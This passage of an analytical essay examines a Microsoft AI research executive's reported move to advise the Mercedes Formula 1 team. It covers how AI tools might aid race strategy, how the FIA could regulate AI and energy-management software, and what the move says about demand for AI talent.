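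The medical projects from his Microsoft years answer only part of that question. The clinicians who corrected InnerEye's outlines had several minutes per scan and could see the whole image. Microsoft's 2025 diagnostic system competed against doctors, so its results don't show what doctors would do with its advice. A strategist may have ten seconds before the car passes the pit entrance, so advice that takes 15 seconds arrives a lap late.

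Suppose engineers choose correctly between two options 80% of the time and an AI tool does so 85% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 29% of decisions, and the tool will be wrong in about 41% of those disagreements. Engineers who remember these mistakes may start to ignore the tool, although they would do better on average to follow it.

But when the two agree, they are right 96% of the time. A tool could therefore help just by confirming the engineers' choice so they can move on. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the engineers and the tool use much of the same data and will often make the same mistake.

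The engineers should overrule the tool when they have information it lacks, such as a driver's report of a vibration that hasn't shown up in the telemetry. This is easier if the tool lists the facts it used, because an engineer can quickly see that the vibration is missing.

Whether a program distracts strategists depends partly on when it gives advice. They will soon ignore one that comments on every lap, and a page of reasoning during a safety car would also distract them. Teams can avoid some of this by preparing answers in advance. Strategists can debate an instruction such as "Stop if a safety car comes out after lap 18" while the race is quiet, then read it in a second when they need it.

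The comparison with medicine is limited in several ways, most obviously by the difference in stakes. A racing team can risk trying an unproven strategy tool in a way that a hospital can't, because a late pit stop loses points and a missed diagnosis can kill a patient.

A race also gives quicker feedback. The team knows the result the same afternoon, while a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. But the result can mislead, because the team doesn't see what would have happened if it had chosen differently. A good decision can look terrible if a safety car comes out a lap later.

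Racing also differs from medicine because rivals can anticipate a team's strategy and respond to it. A rival that expects an undercut can pit first, whereas a disease doesn't change course because a doctor has predicted it. If several teams used similar models, each would also have to predict the recommendations from the others' models.

A Formula 1 team also has fewer cases on which to test a tool than a large hospital does. The hospital may see hundreds of patients with the same condition, enough for a proper trial. A team with two cars, two stops per car and 23 races makes 92 stops in a season. To show with reasonable confidence that a tool is right 85% of the time when the team's engineers are right 80% of the time, it would need to compare about 900 decisions, which would take roughly ten seasons.

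A team can get round this by replaying old races in its simulator, which a hospital can't do so easily with patients. Mercedes could record what the tool recommended and what the engineers chose, then simulate both options many times. The results would be only as good as the simulator, but the team would learn more from them than from a story about one race. Setting up such a test would suit Lee after his trials of GPT-4, and it would fit within a one-year contract.

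### Wolff's preference for the driver

Wolff, the boss of the team Lee would be advising, told Yahoo Finance in November 2026 that when the data and the driver disagree, "I'm siding with the human", according to Scott. Scott concludes that no simulation outranks the driver's judgement at Mercedes.

Wolff's quoted words support a narrower claim. He was talking about an old argument over how the car behaves, in which the engineer describes what the data show and the driver insists the car does something else. Wolff backed the driver because the driver has to feel confident in the car, and he was willing to give up a set-up that looked faster on paper to get that confidence.

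This makes sense for the set-up of a car, because the driver's confidence affects the lap time. If a set-up is 0.1 seconds faster in simulation but the driver doesn't trust it and brakes a little early at every corner, the car will be slower on the track. The argument doesn't apply to pit stops, because the time lost in a stop and the chance of a safety car don't depend on what the driver believes. The strategists can also see the whole field, while the driver sees only a few cars.

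The same interview suggests that Mercedes does rely on simulations during races. Scott reports that at the Singapore Grand Prix, Wolff and his colleagues rapidly calculated when Kimi Antonelli should try to pass another car. So Wolff's view is no obstacle to the kind of strategy model Lee might build, though it may be an obstacle to a tool that tells a driver how the car feels.

Antonelli made a mistake of his own in Las Vegas, the same weekend that Scott's article appeared. On the second-last lap he lifted off the accelerator instead of overtaking Verstappen, and he finished fourth. Wolff said afterwards that lifting off had lost him a chance to win (Recalde, 2026, *Wolff explains how Antonelli’s penultimate lap disaster cost Mercedes a chance*). A driver's judgement can be wrong, but Antonelli had to choose in an instant, and no advice from the pit wall could have reached him in time.

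## How the FIA might govern AI in Formula 1

Lee's fourth task, advising Mercedes on how regulators might govern AI, could mean forecasting what the FIA will do or arguing for particular rules. Neither Lee nor Mercedes is known to have said what AI rules they want.

The FIA has no separate set of rules on AI, but several existing rules limit particular uses of it. In 2026, some drivers began to complain about software that decides when their cars get electrical power.

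### How a rule is made

The 2026 rules come in six parts, from Section A (general provisions) to Section F (work at the factory). According to the FIA's *Section A* (2026), a change normally goes through three bodies:

1. An advisory committee discusses it. The FIA chairs the committee, and the company that holds the sport's commercial rights has a seat. The teams, the engine makers or both also send people, depending on the subject.
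2. The F1 Commission, where the teams vote alongside the FIA and the rights holder, considers the proposal. Separate governance agreements set out how the voting works.
3. The World Motor Sport Council, the FIA's decision-making body for motorsport, gives the final approval.

None of the advisory committees specialises in AI, so a proposal would go to a different one depending on what the AI does:

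| Use of AI | Advisory committee | Who usually attends |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and simulating the car | Technical | Teams' technical directors |
| Managing the engine's energy | Power Unit | Engine makers' technical directors |
| Helping the driver during a race | Sporting | Teams' sporting directors |
| Spending on AI | Financial | Teams' financial directors |

The FIA's technical rules, *Section C* (2025), give engine makers an extra power. Article C1.3.6 requires their approval for any substantive change to the power unit, which is the combustion engine together with its electric motor and battery. Mercedes has a say both as a team and as an engine maker.

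A deal to reduce the cars' electrical power in 2027 and 2028 shows how the process works. Some manufacturers wanted a bigger change, and the FIA announced a compromise on 10 June 2026 (*F1 agrees gradual engine rule changes for 2027 and 2028*, 2026). By then it had the votes it needed (Maher, *F1's next engine era takes shape after major 2027 rule agreement*, 2026). The World Motor Sport Council ratified the changes on 23 June (Formula 1, *FIA’s WMSC ratifies F1 regulatory changes for 2027 and 2028*, 2026), and two days later the FIA published new issues of all six sections of the regulations (FIA, *Regulations*). So the formal steps take little time once the engine makers agree.

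For safety reasons, the FIA can skip the first two bodies and go straight to the Council (Article A9.3.2). It could conceivably use this route for the energy software, because a car with an empty battery slows well before the corner while the car behind may still have full power. In its public comments so far, however, the FIA has treated the software as a problem for the racing rather than for safety.

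The FIA also issues documents that explain the rules, including technical directives. These documents are advisory, and the stewards and the FIA's courts make the final decision on what a rule means. The documents are also normally confidential, so the FIA could tell the teams how it views a use of AI without telling the public.

A team can ask for such an explanation itself, but Article A9.5 requires it to describe the interpretation it wants to adopt and how this would affect its performance. Someone has to explain to the FIA's engineers what an AI model does and doesn't do, and Lee could help with that.

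### Current rules that affect AI

The limits on aerodynamic testing, in Article F4, mention AI by name. Other rules affect it through more general wording.

*F1 Drivers Lose Control* (Hunt, 2026), on the opinionated blog TheJudge13, quotes this rule: "The driver must drive the car alone and unaided." Article B1.8 of the FIA's sporting rules, *Section B* (2026), covers driving.

The FIA has changed its mind about what counts as aid. In 2016 it used this rule to restrict what engineers could tell drivers over the radio. Nico Rosberg of Mercedes lost second place in that year's British Grand Prix because his engineers told him how to get round a gearbox problem. The FIA dropped most of the restrictions later that month.

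Articles C8.1 and C8.2 cover the inspection of software and the car's control electronics. Since 2008 every car has used the same make of control unit, on which the teams and engine makers run their own programs. Article C1.7 lets the FIA check electronic systems by examining their hardware, software and data. The FIA can therefore examine a program on the car much more easily than one on a computer at the factory.

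**Communication with the car.** Articles C8.5 and C8.8 cover telemetry and the driver's radio. Since 2003 the FIA has banned teams from changing the car's settings remotely. An AI model in Brackley can therefore affect the car during a race only if an engineer passes on its advice and the driver acts on it. Software that adapts within a lap has to run on the car.

Article C1.6 covers any new system that the technical rules don't mention. If the FIA allows one, teams may use it only until the end of that season's championship. The F1 Commission then reviews it, and the FIA may ban it if the Commission thinks it adds no value to the sport. Since the technical rules are about the car, this article probably doesn't apply to a design tool at the factory.

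The last rule makes it valuable to forecast the FIA's decisions accurately. Suppose a new system for the car costs $1.5 million and is worth $1 million to the team in each of two seasons. The team gains $500,000 if the FIA allows the system for both seasons, but it should expect to lose money if the chance of a ban after the first season is above 50%.

The FIA's own officials have more freedom. Under Article B1.3.7, stewards may use "any video or electronic means" to help them reach a decision, which seems broad enough to include AI.

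### The dispute over energy software

Almost half of a 2026 car's power can come from its electrical system, as Waterworth (2026), in *F1 drivers fear losing control to ‘AI’ power units*, explains. The battery can't supply that much for a whole lap, so software decides where to use the energy. Engine makers keep the details secret, but published accounts suggest that it works roughly like this:

1. The program starts the lap with a plan for how much electrical power to use at each point on the track.
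2. It follows what the driver and car are doing, including throttle use, wheelspin and time spent accelerating.
3. If the lap departs from the plan, it recalculates how much power to use on the rest of the lap.
4. It learns from each lap and adjusts later plans.

Waterworth puts "AI" in quotation marks and points out that the software neither drives the car nor chooses its line through a corner. F1VILÁG's *Ezért nem kaphatnak teljes irányítást az F1-es pilóták az energiafelhasználás felett* (2026) describes the algorithms as based on machine learning. It isn't public whether they use neural networks or something simpler.

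A small driver error can change the car's speed much later in the lap. In 2026 the combustion engine produces about 400 kilowatts and the electric motor up to 350. Suppose a driver spins the wheels leaving a corner and uses an extra 0.35 megajoules, enough for one second of full electrical power. The program makes up for this by cutting the electric motor for the last second of the next straight, leaving the car with 400 kilowatts instead of 750. At around 300 km/h, the car would end that second roughly 15 km/h slower than with full power. The driver would lose only about three hundredths of a second, but that can mean a lower place in qualifying. If the program cut the power earlier, the car would be slower for the rest of the straight and lose more time.

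Oscar Piastri complained about this kind of difference in July, after losing time on the straights to his McLaren teammate Lando Norris in qualifying for the Belgian Grand Prix. He objected to starting positions "decided by computers behaving or misbehaving". The Spa circuit has long flat-out sections, and Piastri said he drove parts of the lap on the combustion engine alone. Norris agreed that drivers can affect the software but thought the consequences were often out of proportion to what the driver had done. By September Piastri was still saying that drivers were like "passengers" at times, according to *Oscar Piastri makes 'like a passenger' point in F1 AI frustrations* (Nichol, 2026).

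If the program learns from each driver's laps, two drivers in identical cars can end up with different plans. Hunt reports that McLaren's team principal, Andrea Stella, mentioned "self-learning elements" after Piastri was slower than Norris on the straights in Austria. Hunt also reports that George Russell of Mercedes has complained several times that he can't match his teammate's top speed.

Norris had a different problem at the Japanese Grand Prix in Suzuka. He was close behind Lewis Hamilton's Ferrari and wanted to wait until after the last chicane to overtake. He lifted off the accelerator, and the car began to recharge its battery. When he pressed the pedal again, full electrical power carried him past Hamilton too early. That used up his battery, and Hamilton drove straight back past. "I don't want it to deploy, but I can't control it," Norris said afterwards.

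Hunt suggests the program may have mistaken the lift for the chicane and started the burst of power planned for the straight after it. If so, learning wasn't the cause, since a program with a fixed plan could have made the same mistake. A ban on learning would therefore help Piastri more than Norris.

### Does the software break the unaided-driver rule?

Hunt argues that it does, because it can speed up the car when the driver doesn't want it to. The Suzuka example supports this better than the qualifying ones. A driver who asks for full power and gets less has a car that performs badly, but Norris says his car made a move he had decided against.

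However, the rule can't mean that a driver must do everything, since electronics have long controlled the fuel injection and much of the gear change. Asked whether the algorithms break the rule, Fernando Alonso replied that Formula 1 had always been a bit like this, citing the traction control of the mid-2000s. He still wants the algorithms changed, according to F1VILÁG's *Alonso változtatást sürget az F1 erőforrás-algoritmusain* (2026).

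The FIA could sensibly distinguish between software that carries out a driver's request and software that makes the decision. The energy software does some of both, because the driver asks for power with the pedal and the program determines how much of it is electrical.

No team is known to have protested against a rival on these grounds. Teams have little reason to, because their own cars probably use similar software and would be open to the same protest. If a case did arise, the stewards would have to interpret the rule in light of the sport's official objectives. These include sporting fairness, which favours the critics, and innovation, which favours the engine makers.

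### The FIA's reply

Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's single-seater director, answered the complaints in August. He called the drivers' comments understandable and admitted the system was more complex than desirable, F1VILÁG reports. But he rejected a ban on the algorithms, arguing that drivers with complete control would use all their energy leaving the corners and then slow down even more noticeably at the end of the straights.

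He expects the changes for 2027 and 2028 to make the problem smaller without eliminating it. Hunt calls this prediction bizarre, on the grounds that electrical power will be even scarcer. The agreed figures suggest that Tombazis is right:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion power | 400 kW | 420 kW | 450 kW |
| Normal maximum electrical power | 350 kW | 300 kW | 300 kW |
| Share of full power lost with an empty battery | 47% | 42% | 40% |
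| Maximum recharging power | 250 kW | 375 kW | 400 kW |
| Recharging needed for one second of full electrical power | 1.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 0.75 seconds |

(The electrical figure for 2028 follows from the agreed 60/40 split between combustion and electrical power. The last row assumes recharging at the maximum rate and ignores losses.)

Cars will depend less on their batteries and be able to recharge them faster, so the software will have fewer difficult decisions to make. But a driver who drains the battery in 2028 will still lose 40% of the car's power.

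Tombazis's argument against a ban is weaker. It is a good reason not to give the driver an on-off switch, but the FIA could instead allow a program that plans the lap without learning, or require the car to respond to the pedal more predictably.

Mercedes has a direct interest in how the FIA governs AI. McLaren raced with Mercedes engines in 2026, and Hunt writes that the manufacturers introduced the algorithms. If that is true of the McLaren cars, the software that Norris and Piastri criticised came at least partly from Mercedes.

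### The FIA's own use of AI

The FIA is also starting to use AI itself. *La FIA mise à fond sur l'IA d'Amazon pour imaginer la F1* (Boero, 2026) reports that it announced a global partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, on 28 October 2026. The partners want to use AI to help prepare future Formula 1 rules and to support amateur motorsport.

Mitchell reports that part of the work is on the rules for 2030, which could bring a new aerodynamic design and the return of V8 engines. The FIA wants cars to be able to follow each other more closely. A car leaves a wake of slow, turbulent air, often called "dirty air", which reduces the downforce of the car behind and makes overtaking harder.

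To study this, the FIA's engineers have to simulate two cars together under many conditions. Testing 50 designs with the second car at six distances, five sideways positions and four speeds would take 6,000 simulations (50 × 6 × 5 × 4). AWS lets them run thousands at once. AWS's head of motorsports, Michael Aghataher, told Mitchell that the engineers can now judge a design change in hours rather than months.

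The FIA's engineers also use language models to summarise rules and simulation data and to test their ideas for weaknesses. Aghataher describes a further step in which an AI agent would receive a goal such as easier overtaking and try thousands of designs and rules by itself. He presents this as the focus of AWS's innovation and doesn't claim that the FIA already works that way.

Such an agent would have to deal with the fact that the FIA doesn't design the cars that race. It writes a rule, and each team then looks for the fastest car the rule allows, even if that car leaves a terrible wake. The FIA's problem therefore has two levels:

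Best rule = the rule for which W(fastest car allowed under that rule) is smallest

Here W is the downforce that a following car loses. An agent that only looked for a car with a clean wake would solve an easier problem, and the teams could undo its work within a season. A better agent would also look for loopholes in each draft rule, as the teams would. That may be the most useful thing AI could do for the FIA, which has to anticipate what 11 teams of engineers will do.

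Through the partnership, the FIA gets help with AI from AWS, which sells it. AWS would benefit from rules that allow more cloud computing, and it competes with Mercedes' partner Microsoft and Red Bull's partner Oracle. There is no sign that these interests have affected any rule.

### Five ways to limit AI

The known public positions are mostly about the energy software. The FIA opposes a complete ban, and Alonso wants changes. Piastri and Norris are critical but have not proposed a detailed alternative. Stella explained a difference in speed without taking a side. The rest of this comparison is analysis.

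| Approach | How the FIA could check | Who would gain | How a team could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the computing used for AI | Usage records from teams and cloud companies | Teams without a large cloud partner | Use a model that somebody else trained |
| Count AI predictions as tests | A log of every prediction | Lower-placed teams, which have larger test allowances | Use a model that suggests shapes without predicting forces |
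| Ban functions on the car | Inspection of the car's software | Engine makers with weaker software | Replace learning with thousands of prepared responses |
| Require disclosure | Audits and reports from staff | The FIA, and rival teams if it publishes the details | Describe the system vaguely |
| Rely on the cost cap | The existing review of accounts | Teams that get the most from each dollar | Get AI services below their real price |

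A cap on computing suits airflow simulations because a team runs them itself, on machines the FIA knows about. But Microsoft might spend months training a general AI model that Mercedes then uses for an hour. If the FIA counted only that hour, the cap would hardly matter, but if it also counted the training, a team could break the cap by letting its staff use an ordinary chatbot. A cap would therefore make sense only for models that a team trains on its own data.

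Counting predictions as tests would settle the uncertainty about surrogate models in Article F4. It would hurt Mercedes most at the start of 2027, when the team will have the smallest test allowance. But a computer can make a million predictions overnight, and one missing log file could hide more predictions than the number of tests a team is allowed in a year. The FIA would find it much easier to enforce a rule that did not count predictions as tests.

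A ban on functions that learn in the car is the easiest of the five to enforce. The FIA could copy a program and its settings before qualifying and compare them afterwards, and any unexplained difference would suggest that the program had learned. A team could respond by preparing the program's responses at the factory. If it divided the lap into 30 parts and allowed for 20 battery levels and 10 levels of grip, it would need 30 × 20 × 10 = 6,000 responses. The program wouldn't learn on the track, but the driver might find it as hard to predict as one that did.

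So it would be better to regulate what the car does than how the software works. For example, the FIA could require that after a driver lifts off, the electrical power stays off until the driver presses a button. It could check this from telemetry without deciding whether the program counts as AI. The rule would have let Norris stay behind Hamilton at Suzuka, but it would give drivers one more thing to do. The engine makers would probably have to approve it, because it would change how the power unit works.

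Disclosure would help the FIA find out what teams use AI for before it tries to limit that use. The FIA already has strong powers to check what a team tells it. Under Appendix A3 of Section A, it can demand access to a team's devices and cloud accounts and copy the data. If the team objects, the FIA may secure the data at once but can't read it until a judge has ruled. Team staff can also report their employer through an ethics hotline.

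Deciding what a team must disclose is difficult. An engineer who fits a curve to 20 simulations in a spreadsheet is doing a simple version of what a surrogate model does, and a rule that covered both would overwhelm the FIA with paperwork. Publishing the details would also give teams less reason to invent, so confidential reports are more realistic.

If the FIA relies on the cost cap, it doesn't have to define AI. Each team can decide whether to spend its money on an engineer, a wind tunnel part or an AI model. This is a good argument for leaving most office and factory uses alone. But as AI gets cheaper, teams can buy more of it under the same cap, so the cap may limit AI less each year. The cap also doesn't protect a driver whose car accelerates at the wrong moment.

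The FIA should probably regulate the car's behaviour directly, say clearly whether AI predictions count as aerodynamic tests, and let the cost cap limit other uses of AI. Confidential disclosure by teams would be an easy way to learn whether more rules are needed.

### Should a team's advisor help shape the rules?

Lee told Fortune that he would advise the team, and Herrera's article doesn't mention him dealing with the FIA. Mercedes' technical director would usually represent the team on the technical committee, but the FIA may invite anyone to a meeting, so Lee could attend one.

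The best reason to involve someone like Lee is that rules on AI are easy to write badly. Before a committee voted on a ban on learning, for example, an expert could point out that it would still allow prepared responses. Teams already help write the rules on wings and engines for the same reason. Without the teams' experts, the FIA would also depend more on its own staff and on AWS.

The main objection is that Lee would be paid by a team with a large stake in the rules. Mercedes would benefit if the FIA didn't count predictions as tests, and as an engine maker it may also want to protect its energy software. Lee could give honest technical advice and still spend more time on the flaws in rules that would hurt Mercedes.

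A second objection is that a person who helps write a rule learns where its gaps are. Mercedes could start working on a loophole while its rivals were still reading the final text. Lee's contract is also expected to last only a year or two, and he could take that knowledge to another team afterwards.

These risks are manageable in the committees because the members include rivals with opposite interests. A team near the bottom of the championship has a strong incentive to challenge Mercedes on whether predictions should count, although it may not have an expert of Lee's standing to make the case. The FIA could reduce that imbalance by hiring an independent specialist.

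Private requests for clarification are riskier. If Lee helped Mercedes explain a new use of AI to the FIA, no rival would be there to question the explanation. Article A9.5.4 allows the FIA to send its answer to all the teams, with confidential details removed, but doesn't require it to. Requiring this for questions about AI would be fairer.

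## What the move shows about demand for AI experts

In his article, Herrera called Lee's move "further proof" that AI is reshaping the job market, even at the top of large American companies. He cited competition for AI experts from industries outside Silicon Valley, and a run of departures from Microsoft while its chief executive, Satya Nadella, reorganises the company around AI. Demand for AI experts is certainly high, but it is much harder to show that this demand is drawing them out of the technology industry, or that it explains why Lee is leaving.

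### Who left Microsoft in 2026

Herrera named four other senior executives who left in 2026 or said they would. The details below come from Engadget's *Another longtime Microsoft executive is retiring*, Herrera's *Microsoft head of communications Frank Shaw leaving after nearly 30 years* (2026), and Millward's *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (2026).

| Executive | Job | Timing | Stated reason |
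|---|---|---|---|
| Phil Spencer | Head of gaming | Left in February | Retirement, after 38 years |
| Rajesh Jha | Head of Windows, Office and Teams | Announced in March | Retirement, after more than 35 years and a long-planned succession |
| Frank Shaw | Chief communications officer | Announced in September, leaves at the end of the year | Time to try something new |
| Ryan Roslansky | Head of LinkedIn and Office | Announced around 1 October, leaves at the end of the year | Did not want to move his family from the San Francisco area to Redmond |

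None of the four is known to have left for a job in AI, so their departures are weak evidence of whether other employers are competing for AI experts. They are better evidence that AI is changing what Microsoft wants from its executives. In March, Nadella put Jacob Andreou, a 33-year-old who had joined the year before, in charge of work on Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Nadella did not replace Jha, and had four of Jha's deputies report directly to him instead. Roslansky was one of them, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives*.

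Roslansky oversaw Office while Microsoft was building it into Copilot. He wrote that leading the next phase well would mean "being in Redmond full time, every day". He gave his family as his reason for leaving, but AI may have contributed by changing the job.

Microsoft was also reducing its staff. In April it offered buyouts for the first time, to long-serving employees, and more than 30% of those eligible accepted. In July it cut about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in gaming (Endicott, *AI is changing how work gets done*, 2026). Amy Coleman, the company's chief people officer, said AI was changing how people work but was not replacing those jobs. On 26 October Microsoft offered financial support to employees who chose to leave. About 60,000 people in the United States, Canada, Britain and India were eligible, roughly 27% of full-time staff (EconoTimes, *Microsoft's Nadella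 Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer*, 2026).

No public evidence links any of this to Lee. The July cuts mainly affected a different part of the company, and the October offer came nearly four weeks after he announced his departure. That offer was also limited to staff at internal level 70 or below, which almost certainly excluded Lee, who was a president. It isn't public whether he was eligible for the April buyout, but he announced his departure about five months later.

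### What might have pushed Lee out

Changes to Microsoft's research are a more plausible reason for Lee to leave. In early September the company moved AI Frontiers, a laboratory of about 50 people, from Microsoft Research into its Microsoft AI division. John Langford left soon afterwards. He had helped found the laboratory in 2023, when Lee was running Microsoft Research. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) wrote that Microsoft AI cared about building larger models and not about research, and that the laboratory's other founding leaders had reached similar conclusions.

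Langford was on the losing side of the dispute he describes. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft Research said AI Frontiers would continue its work under the new structure. Lee had given up leading Microsoft Research six months before AI Frontiers moved. He may have disliked the decision, but he is not known to have commented on it.

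Another possible reason is that Microsoft has recently focused Copilot on business customers rather than on general or medical use, as Herrera notes. Someone who had spent years on medical AI might well have found that discouraging, though this too is a guess.

Lee attributes the move to his boyhood wish to race. That explains why the Mercedes job appealed to him, but not necessarily why he left Microsoft. He announced his departure about two weeks before he told Fortune about the new job, and it isn't public whether he already had the offer. If he did, racing may be the whole reason; otherwise, he must have had another reason to leave.

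It is also unclear who has taken over his work. Igor Tsyganskiy succeeded him only at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft is not known to have named a new president of Microsoft Science. GeekWire reported that Lee had planned to start there with "virtual patients", AI simulations for biomedical research. The future of that work is not public. Microsoft did explain who would take over Jha's and Roslansky's teams when they announced their departures.

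### Hiring and sponsorship in Formula 1

The closest parallel to Lee's move is at another racing team. On 2 June 2026, Williams (2026) announced that James Smith had joined as chief information officer. According to *Williams F1 team hires AI and data expert*, the post is new and part of the team's senior leadership.

Herrera correctly describes Smith as someone who once worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but leaves out the start-up he co-founded before joining a racing team. Smith spent ten years at Google and DeepMind, then co-founded Human Native AI, which the internet company Cloudflare bought earlier in 2026. His background also differs from Lee's. At Google he led teams that built products and data systems, including one for Android that more than 3,000 engineers used. That experience is closest to the second of Lee's tasks, connecting departments and their data.

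Smith's appointment is better evidence of demand than Lee's plan. Williams confirmed it publicly and gave him an executive post, while Lee expects to be an advisor on a one-year contract. James Vowles, the Williams team principal, called the ability to use data and AI across a team "the latest battleground in F1".

Still, the teams mostly fill their senior technical jobs from one another. In the spring of 2026, Williams also hired Steve Booth from Alpine as head of vehicle engineering and Dan Milner from Mercedes as a chief engineer. Cadillac, the newest team, hired from Red Bull, Ferrari and Mercedes, according to Formula 1's *Cadillac recruit technical leaders from Red Bull and Ferrari*. Two senior AI appointments, one of them unconfirmed, are a small part of senior technical hiring across the 11 teams.

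The research company Ampere Analysis counted eight new AI partnerships in Formula 1 in the six months to May 2026, including the one between Williams and Anthropic, TechCentral reported. These figures don't measure demand for AI experts, because in a sponsorship deal the technology company gives the team money or services in return for publicity, whereas a team that hires an expert spends its own money.

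Technology companies spent an estimated $769 million sponsoring Formula 1 teams in 2025, 41% more than the year before and about 30% of the teams' $2.54 billion in sponsorship income. Adam Lewis, an analyst at Ampere, said large companies use the sport as a "launchpad and spotlight" for their AI products. So the eight deals mainly show that AI companies want customers and attention.

Some deals include technical work. Peter Kenyon, an advisor to the Williams board, said the team's technical staff were working with Anthropic to find uses for its AI. A partner's engineers could reduce a team's need to hire its own experts, but the team would still need independent advice on the partner's products. By June, Williams had an AI partner and a new executive with AI experience. Mercedes would have a similar combination if Lee joined.

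### Where AI researchers go

Researchers who leave a large AI laboratory seem mostly to join a competitor. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported where people had gone after leaving DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026:

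| Destination | Share of leavers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% |
| Meta | 21% |
| OpenAI | 14% |
| Everywhere else | 40% |

The last row includes people who started their own companies or joined other AI firms, so the share who left for a different industry must be below 40%, and probably far below. The best-known people who left also stayed in AI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic in June, and Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August to launch a start-up.

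Zeki's figures leave out managers and executives, so for people in Lee's position there are only individual examples. Mazhar Mohammed left Microsoft after more than 33 years to become a vice president at Amazon Web Services, according to Stiffler (2026) in *Tech Moves*. Rohit Prasad, a former senior vice president at Amazon who led its work on AI models, became chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to Stiffler and Bishop (2026) in *Tech Moves*. Prasad's move is more like Lee's, but robotics is much closer to AI than motor racing is. There are few public examples of senior AI researchers moving to an industry as distant as racing.

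A much larger data set covers ordinary moves between companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, started from about 535 million employment records and followed workers who changed jobs between 2010 and 2022. They compared people leaving AI jobs with people leaving other jobs in the same sector:

Expected moves = AI workers leaving a sector × share of its other leavers who join technology companies

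In the United States in 2022, AI workers who left their jobs were more likely to join technology companies than their colleagues who left, and this was true in every sector. Lee plans to move in the opposite direction, from Microsoft to a Formula 1 team.

AI hiring also became more concentrated. Across the three regions that Li and colleagues studied, the 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

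The same study gives some support to Herrera's view. Li and colleagues ranked companies by how well they attracted AI workers, giving more weight to hires from other highly ranked companies. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were in the American top ten. In Europe, only one of the top ten was a technology company, and Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen were in the top five. Industrial companies, including carmakers, were already competing for AI workers in 2022, particularly in Europe, where Mercedes is based.

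These results are a poor guide to Lee's move, though. Li and colleagues studied only publicly traded companies and moves within one region, while Lee would go from an American company to a privately owned English team. Their data also end in 2022, before most companies began using generative AI.

Pay helps explain why so few researchers leave for other industries. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. The top 1% of researchers in industry earned at least $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001, adjusted for inflation. Researchers who left universities increasingly went to large, long-established companies, as Lee did in 2010.

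A salary of $1.94 million would be about 0.9% of a Formula 1 team's $215 million cost cap, which is a lot for one person when the team also has to pay for the car. Unless the cap's exclusion for a team's three highest-paid people helped, the team would struggle to outbid a technology company for a researcher at that salary. It has a better chance of hiring someone who wants the job for reasons other than money.

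### Three explanations for the move

Lee seems to be such a person, and the most direct evidence is for a personal choice late in his career. Nearly 40 years after his doctorate, he had already given up Microsoft Research to do less management. A short advisory contract with a racing team continues that move away from management and matches the reason he gave.

But a personal choice explains only why Lee would accept. Mercedes also had to want an AI advisor, and Lee says it created a new role and thought of him for it. That shows demand from outside the technology industry, and it is the best support Lee's case offers for Herrera's claim.

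The team's partnership with Microsoft could explain why it thought of Lee, though no one has confirmed this. If Mercedes met Lee through Microsoft, it may not have competed with other employers for him, and the appointment would show more about the value of contacts than about the job market.

These explanations can be true together. Most likely, Mercedes wanted more help with AI, knew of Lee or could easily find him, and made an offer that suited a man who loves cars. Herrera's phrase "further proof" is therefore too strong. Lee's plan shows that a leading racing team thinks an AI expert might be worth a senior role, and that a prominent researcher is willing to take it. It can't show how often such moves happen or whether they are becoming more common.

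News coverage makes such moves look more common than they are, because journalists are more likely to write about a research executive who joins a racing team than one who joins another software company. Technology executives also went into sport before the AI boom. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's former chief executive, left its board in 2014 to concentrate on his basketball team, the Los Angeles Clippers. His departure had nothing to do with a shortage of software executives.

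A proper test would count the senior AI people leaving technology companies each year and record which industries they joined. If 3% had gone outside technology in 2021 and 10% in 2026, Herrera would have a good case. What Mercedes does when Lee's contract ends will also provide some evidence. Hiring another AI expert to replace him would show that the team needed the role, while dropping the role would suggest that it depended on Lee himself.
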